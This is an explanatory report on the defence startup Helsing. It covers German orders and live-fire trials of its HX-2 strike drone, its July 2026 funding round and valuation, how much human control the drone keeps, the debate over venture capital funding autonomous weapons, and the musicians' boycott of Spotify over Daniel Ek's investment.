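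The order is weaker evidence that the HX-2 works than it may seem. The German army tested the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus in December 2025, and people familiar with the trials told Bloomberg that both outperformed Rheinmetall's entry, according to DroneXL (2026). But Rheinmetall had failed to produce a working prototype, so this was an easy comparison. Germany was also prepared to overlook failures by Stark. In November 2025 the Virtus missed both of its targets in an exercise in Kenya, and one drone's battery caught fire in a separate German trial, according to The Jerusalem Post. Three months later, Stark still received a first order as large as Helsing's. Rheinmetall got its own approval in April 2026. Germany was evidently trying to build up several suppliers quickly, which helps Helsing's sales but denies it the dominant position that its valuation might seem to require.

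The army carried out live-fire trials in the week of 9 November 2026, with key parts at its weapons test centre in Meppen. Both the HX-2 and the Virtus passed, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). The procurement office did not disclose how many drones it fired or how many hit. The trials covered the last part of an attack, from the approach to the effect of the warhead, so they show whether an HX-2 can hit and destroy a target under test conditions, but do not settle Bloomberg's complaints about launching and missing software. Neither drone has completed qualification, the full set of tests the army requires before using a weapon. First deliveries for training were due before the end of 2026, and the German brigade in Lithuania is to receive the drones in 2027.

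### The July 2026 round

On 13 July 2026, between the order and the trials, Helsing announced that it had raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. This time the company published the valuation itself. It also said that investors had wanted to put in considerably more than it was willing to take.

Helsing's valuation rose by a third in euros, from €12 billion in June 2025 to €16 billion, the figure Doll (2026) gives in *Helsing closes billion-euro funding round*. Comparing the new valuation in dollars, $18 billion, with the old one in euros would overstate the rise at 50%. On the day of the announcement, Nieuws.nl's *Helsing haalt $1,8 mrd op* (2026) converted the $1.8 billion raised to about €1.6 billion. If the €16 billion includes this new money, the company was worth €14.4 billion before the round, and its share price had risen about 20% in 13 months. Because the conversion is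 rounded, the gain could be anywhere from about 16% to 24%. That is a respectable return, but the share price had more than doubled in the 11 months before June 2025.

The new price makes it hard to argue that only an insider would have accepted the €12 billion valuation in 2025, a doubt that Ek's double role had raised. Dragoneer, one of the two lead investors in 2026, was not among the investors Helsing had named before. New investors knew of Bloomberg's reports and the German order, had presumably seen accounts that are not public, and still paid more per share than Prima Materia had.

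Both prices may still have been too high. The 2026 investors were betting on future orders, as the 2025 investors were, and enthusiasm for defence companies can raise both prices. The 2026 price also has the usual weaknesses of a venture valuation, since it is based on the sale of only a tenth of the company. The 2026 round provides no evidence about revenue, and the $1.8 billion it raised lets Helsing keep developing weapons for years without having to prove that enough governments will buy them.

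The earlier investors' gains are on paper until they can sell. At the July 2026 price, €100 invested in the 2024 round is worth about €276, and €100 invested in the 2025 round about €120. If all shares rank equally and Helsing has issued no others, the 2024 investors would profit from a sale of the company above about €5.8 billion, and the 2025 investors from a sale above €13.3 billion.

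## The debate over private investors funding autonomous weapons

Critics say Helsing's investors are paying for machines that decide whom to kill. Whether that is true depends on how much the HX-2, Helsing's main strike drone, does without a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to Helsing, the HX-2 could work this way, but the company has chosen to keep a person in charge of the decision to attack.

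### How autonomous the HX-2 is

Co-founder Niklas Köhler described to journalists how an HX-2 attack works, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. The drone receives a target's coordinates and a short description, such as a battle tank in position. The operator launches it, and it flies to the area and finds the target by itself. The operator then confirms the target, and the drone attacks on its own.

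Helsing describes the drone's operator as "on the loop", which normally means that a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. But if the drone has to wait for a person's confirmation, the operator is "in the loop", a stricter form of human control.

It is less clear what happens when jamming cuts the radio link. Simon Brünjes, Helsing's head of land systems, said in July 2025 that a drone that loses contact breaks off the attack and flies back to where it last had a connection, where a person decides again (Resilience Media, *How Helsing Sees the World*, 2025). But Helsing also advertises that the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal" (quoted in Wccftech, *Helsing claims its HX-2 AI drones would deter a land invasion*).

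Both statements can be true if a drone that loses contact before the operator's confirmation turns back and one that loses contact afterwards carries on. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* supports this reading, since it describes software that keeps the drone on its target during the final approach even if the link fails. In that case, a person has chosen the target but can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside it. At the HX-2's top speed of about 220 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes around 16 seconds.

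Brünjes said that Helsing could technically remove the person altogether but had decided against it on moral grounds. He had seen targets near the Ukrainian front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic. But he added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because an army that kept to such limits might lose to one that did not. Helsing's chief scientist, Antoine Bordes, made no such exception when he told students at École Polytechnique that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". The difference matters because Germany is buying the HX-2 to deter a full-scale war with Russia.

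Brünjes also told Janes that Ukraine would not use the drone's automatic target recognition, the software that detects and classifies objects, because of the danger to civilians. The Ukrainian crew that DW visited in 2026 did let the AI pick out targets, which crew members then confirmed, but their commander said the drone could not yet tell a working vehicle from a destroyed one.

How much protection that confirmation gives depends on the operator. Helsing acknowledges in its ethics statement that workload, tiredness, screen design and how reliable people think the system is all affect how well they check an AI's work. An exhausted operator directing several drones may approve whatever the software proposes. According to Barone (2026), in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, Helsing's training simulator is partly meant to help by teaching operators the system's limits and how to decide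 under pressure.

No treaty defines how much human control over autonomous weapons is enough. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and others blocked a UN arms conference from opening negotiations on a binding treaty in November 2026, and governments instead gave a group of experts until 2028 to draft a text whose legal force is still undecided.

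### Investors who need fast growth

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has made the most detailed case against venture funding of weapons. She is also vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on autonomous weapons. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) begins with how venture funds make their returns. About 6% of venture deals produce 60% of the returns, so the few successes have to grow enormously within 10 to 12 years to make up for the rest.

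High returns are harder to earn in defence, where a company buying a startup usually pays one or two times what investors put in, while a software startup may sell for 10 or 15 times. Investors in a weapons startup therefore need it to become big enough for the stock market, which Schwarz says takes growth of 50 to 100 times. She expects companies under this pressure to overpromise, tolerate mistakes and push armies to buy on the investors' timetable. She argues that society adjusts when a mattress startup does this, but when a weapons startup does, people near the target suffer the consequences. In *When War Becomes a Tech Product*, Schwarz accuses such companies of treating war as "a beta test", the stage at which a software firm lets customers find the faults. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, also doubts in *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* that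 startup habits suit armies, which depend on reliability and accountability.

Helsing has grown at the speed Schwarz describes. She says funding rounds usually come 12 to 18 months apart, and Helsing's last three came after 10, 11 and 13 months. Its share price rose roughly eightfold between September 2023 and July 2026. Torsten Reil, another founder, told journalists in July 2025 that Helsing was not planning a stock market listing "right now" and would never sell itself to another company. If he keeps to that, the funds can only get their money out through a listing or by selling their shares to other investors, and both require Helsing to keep growing.

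Gundbert Scherf, the third founder, told Janes that Helsing was making no profit on the HX-2s it supplied to Ukraine. This is a good answer to accusations of profiteering, but not to Schwarz's argument. She argues that venture-backed companies are built to produce growth rather than profit, and an order filled at cost still helps raise the company's valuation in its next funding round.

The founders mainly reply that Russia, not investors, sets the pace. "Deterrence is only credible if you can move fast," Scherf said at the July 2025 briefing. Reil said there that Russia makes or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and puts most of them into storage, presumably for use outside Ukraine. Ek told the Financial Times that he was "100 per cent convinced that this is the right thing for Europe", according to The Fader. The Recursive's *Europe’s defense tech debate needs context, not moral panic*,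 a direct response to Schwarz, accepts that her ethical questions are important. But it argues that private capital is filling gaps left by decades of underinvestment, and that "speed does not equal recklessness".

The HX-2's early months at the front partly support Schwarz's argument. IMI, a German research group critical of the military, quotes a report in Die Welt that several drones crashed straight after launch, even though Helsing staff had come to the front to help. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown there to fundamentally assess the drone's performance in war. When DW published that answer in July 2026, Ukraine and Germany had already ordered more than 10,000 of the drones, so armies had committed to the weapon before anyone could say how well it worked in war.

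In the same reporting, however, a sergeant in the Ukrainian unit said that the older HF-1 had also performed badly at first, that Helsing improved it in response to soldiers' complaints, and that it has since hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk. An army that is short of weapons may prefer a flawed drone that improves to a finished one that arrives in five years.

The record also does not show that venture capital caused the haste. Germany approved a strike drone from Rheinmetall, a long-established, publicly traded company, soon after the failed prototype too. War and rearmament push every supplier to hurry, and Helsing's case alone cannot show how much its investors add to that pressure.

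There is no public sign that Helsing's investors have pressed for full autonomy, though their need for growth might give them reason to, since a drone that needs no operator's approval is easier to use in large numbers. Calibre Defence points out that Western armed forces want a person in the loop anyway, so this restraint has probably done the company little harm. It would be harder to maintain if a large customer asked Helsing to take the person out.

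### Who decides what armies need

Schwarz also objects that venture-backed companies build products before a defence ministry has worked out what it needs, then persuade the government that it has a gap the products would fill. Her main examples are American. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, held stakes in military startups while he chaired a national commission that urged the Pentagon in 2021 to buy AI faster. Schwarz does not study Helsing, but she thinks the same thing is happening outside the United States. One of the investors she names, General Catalyst, backs both Helsing and its American competitor Anduril.

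Helsing agrees that it builds before governments place orders, and is proud of doing so. "We can't wait for government to give us R&D contracts," Reil said at the 2025 briefing. The company told the journalists that older arms makers spend around 3% on research and development, while venture-funded ones spend 30–40% without waiting for an order. The HX-2 followed this pattern. Fiorenza reports in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* that it was already in production when the German armed forces announced two contracts for strike drones in April 2025 so that troops could try them out.

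Helsing staff also told journalists that the German army would use up to 2,000 drones a day in a full-scale war, or 120,000 in the first 60 days. Because Russia might destroy 40–50% of the stockpile in the opening hours, they put the real requirement nearer 200,000. At about €63,000 each, the price implied by Germany's 2026 order, 200,000 drones would cost €12.6 billion, slightly more than investors' recent valuation of the whole company, though an order of that size would surely lower the price. The staff said they got these figures from a briefing, so the army itself may be the source, but the journalists heard them from the company that would fill the order.

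Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who represents General Catalyst on Helsing's board, advises founders in Sifted to get close to the customer by spending "real time with defence ministries and policymakers" and hiring people who speak their language. She presents this as the only way to understand a difficult market. Schwarz argues that investors use such networks to shape the market to suit their companies. Both descriptions could fit the same meeting, and the public record does not include what Helsing and officials have said to each other in private.

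One counterargument is that a startup cannot make a government buy its weapons. Only states buy strike drones, and Germany's government also has to license their export. Helsing argues along these lines in its ethics statement, writing that democracies should have control over "the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved". Germany has kept that control at least over quantity. It ordered about 4,300 HX-2s, roughly 2% of the 200,000 that Helsing's staff had mentioned, and parliament capped what the army could add without a new vote. Helsing also did not create the need for strike drones, since both sides in Ukraine were already using them when the company began developing one in late 2023.

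Helsing's founders add that investors, not taxpayers, lose the money if no army wants a weapon. This is an advantage, though the public pays for it later through Helsing's higher margins. The public also bears the risk that a supplier goes bankrupt after its drones enter service, which may leave the army without the software updates that keep the drones useful against new kinds of jamming. Reil said in October 2025 that the industry was in a bubble and that 80% of Europe's defence startups "probably won't make it", according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025).

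### What outsiders can check

Schwarz also says that venture capital is "not known for its transparency", and Helsing's record supports her. The company held its first press day in July 2025, four years after its founding and a month after investors valued it at €12 billion. Journalists had to leave their phones and computers in a secure room. Helsing has never published the group's revenue or said how much each investor paid. It did not answer when DW asked in April 2026 about the HX-2's hit rate.

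According to The Fader, Helsing also gave no answer when WIRED asked in 2023 whether it would sell to countries whose governments had stripped judges of their independence and cracked down on LGBTQ rights. The question matters because the promise to sell only to democracies is one of the company's central ethical commitments, and such countries would test it.

Helsing's ethics statement says that military AI should be "understandable, transparent and auditable". The company may mean that its customers should be able to examine it, which they can. The German army has fired the HX-2 in its own trials and knows how many hit, but the public does not. There are good reasons to keep such figures from Russia, and arms makers listed on the stock market also keep them secret. But military secrecy does not justify withholding annual revenue or leaving the question about courts and LGBTQ rights unanswered.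 Schwarz sees the investors' exit as a source of pressure, but an exit through a stock market listing would force Helsing to publish its finances, which would partly meet her complaint about transparency.

### The Spotify boycott

Musicians objected because they did not want money from their songs to fund weapons. Ek's first investment in Helsing, in 2021, had already brought calls to boycott Spotify, and the June 2025 round revived them. Within two weeks, the American rock band Deerhoof announced that it would take its music off the service because it did not want its songs to help kill people. Xiu Xiu, another American band, said that Spotify "uses music money to invest in AI war drones". The Australian group King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard left in July, also because of Ek's investment.

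In September the British group Massive Attack followed. It said that fans' money and musicians' work "ultimately funds lethal, dystopian technologies", according to *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In mid-November a collective of more than 160 Basque musicians and bands began its own boycott and also objected to Spotify's pay and treatment of artists.

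Xiu Xiu's version is wrong as worded, because the money came from Prima Materia, not Spotify. Massive Attack's wording is easier to defend, since Spotify made Ek a billionaire and he has put part of his wealth into Helsing. A listener's subscription contributes very little to Helsing this way, but the musicians objected to contributing at all.

Some of the protest rested on an unsupported claim that Israel was using Helsing's technology in Gaza. The EBU attributed the confusion largely to how musicians announced their decisions. Massive Attack announced its departure directly after a statement about No Music for Genocide, a campaign by more than 1,000 musicians and labels to remove their music from streaming services in Israel. The group said the two causes were separate, but many people conflated them. Xiu Xiu suggested a connection with Israel in a later post but gave no evidence. The same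 month, activists threw red paint over an FC Barcelona shop and said that the chief executive of Spotify, which sponsors the club, was linked to a weapons company "used by Israel". Some reports on the boycott by the Basque collective, a pro-Palestinian group, also repeated the claim.

Others pointed to Helsing's shareholder Saab, which has suppliers in Israel, but those suppliers do not show where Helsing's drones go. Helsing said in September 2025 that its technology was in use in only one war zone, Ukraine. Outsiders cannot fully confirm this because the company publishes no full list of customers, but the EBU found nothing to contradict it.

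Spotify responded that Helsing was a completely separate company. An employee running one of its official accounts replied to Massive Attack, saying that Helsing was not involved in Gaza and offering to talk about royalties instead. When journalists asked about Ek's investment, Spotify referred them to Helsing's statement.

The boycott did no visible damage to Spotify's business in 2025. In the third quarter, the service passed 700 million monthly users, and its paying subscribers and revenue were both 12% higher than a year earlier. These figures are early, however, because the quarter ended less than two weeks after Massive Attack's announcement and well before the Basque boycott. Spotify might also have grown faster without the protests.

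At the end of September 2025, Ek announced that he would step down as Spotify's chief executive in January 2026 and become executive chairman. Spotify said the change was unrelated to the controversy. Ek had told the Financial Times in June that he was sure people would criticise the investment and that he was "not concerned about it". He was still co-chairman of Helsing in 2026, and the company raised a far larger sum that July despite the boycott.
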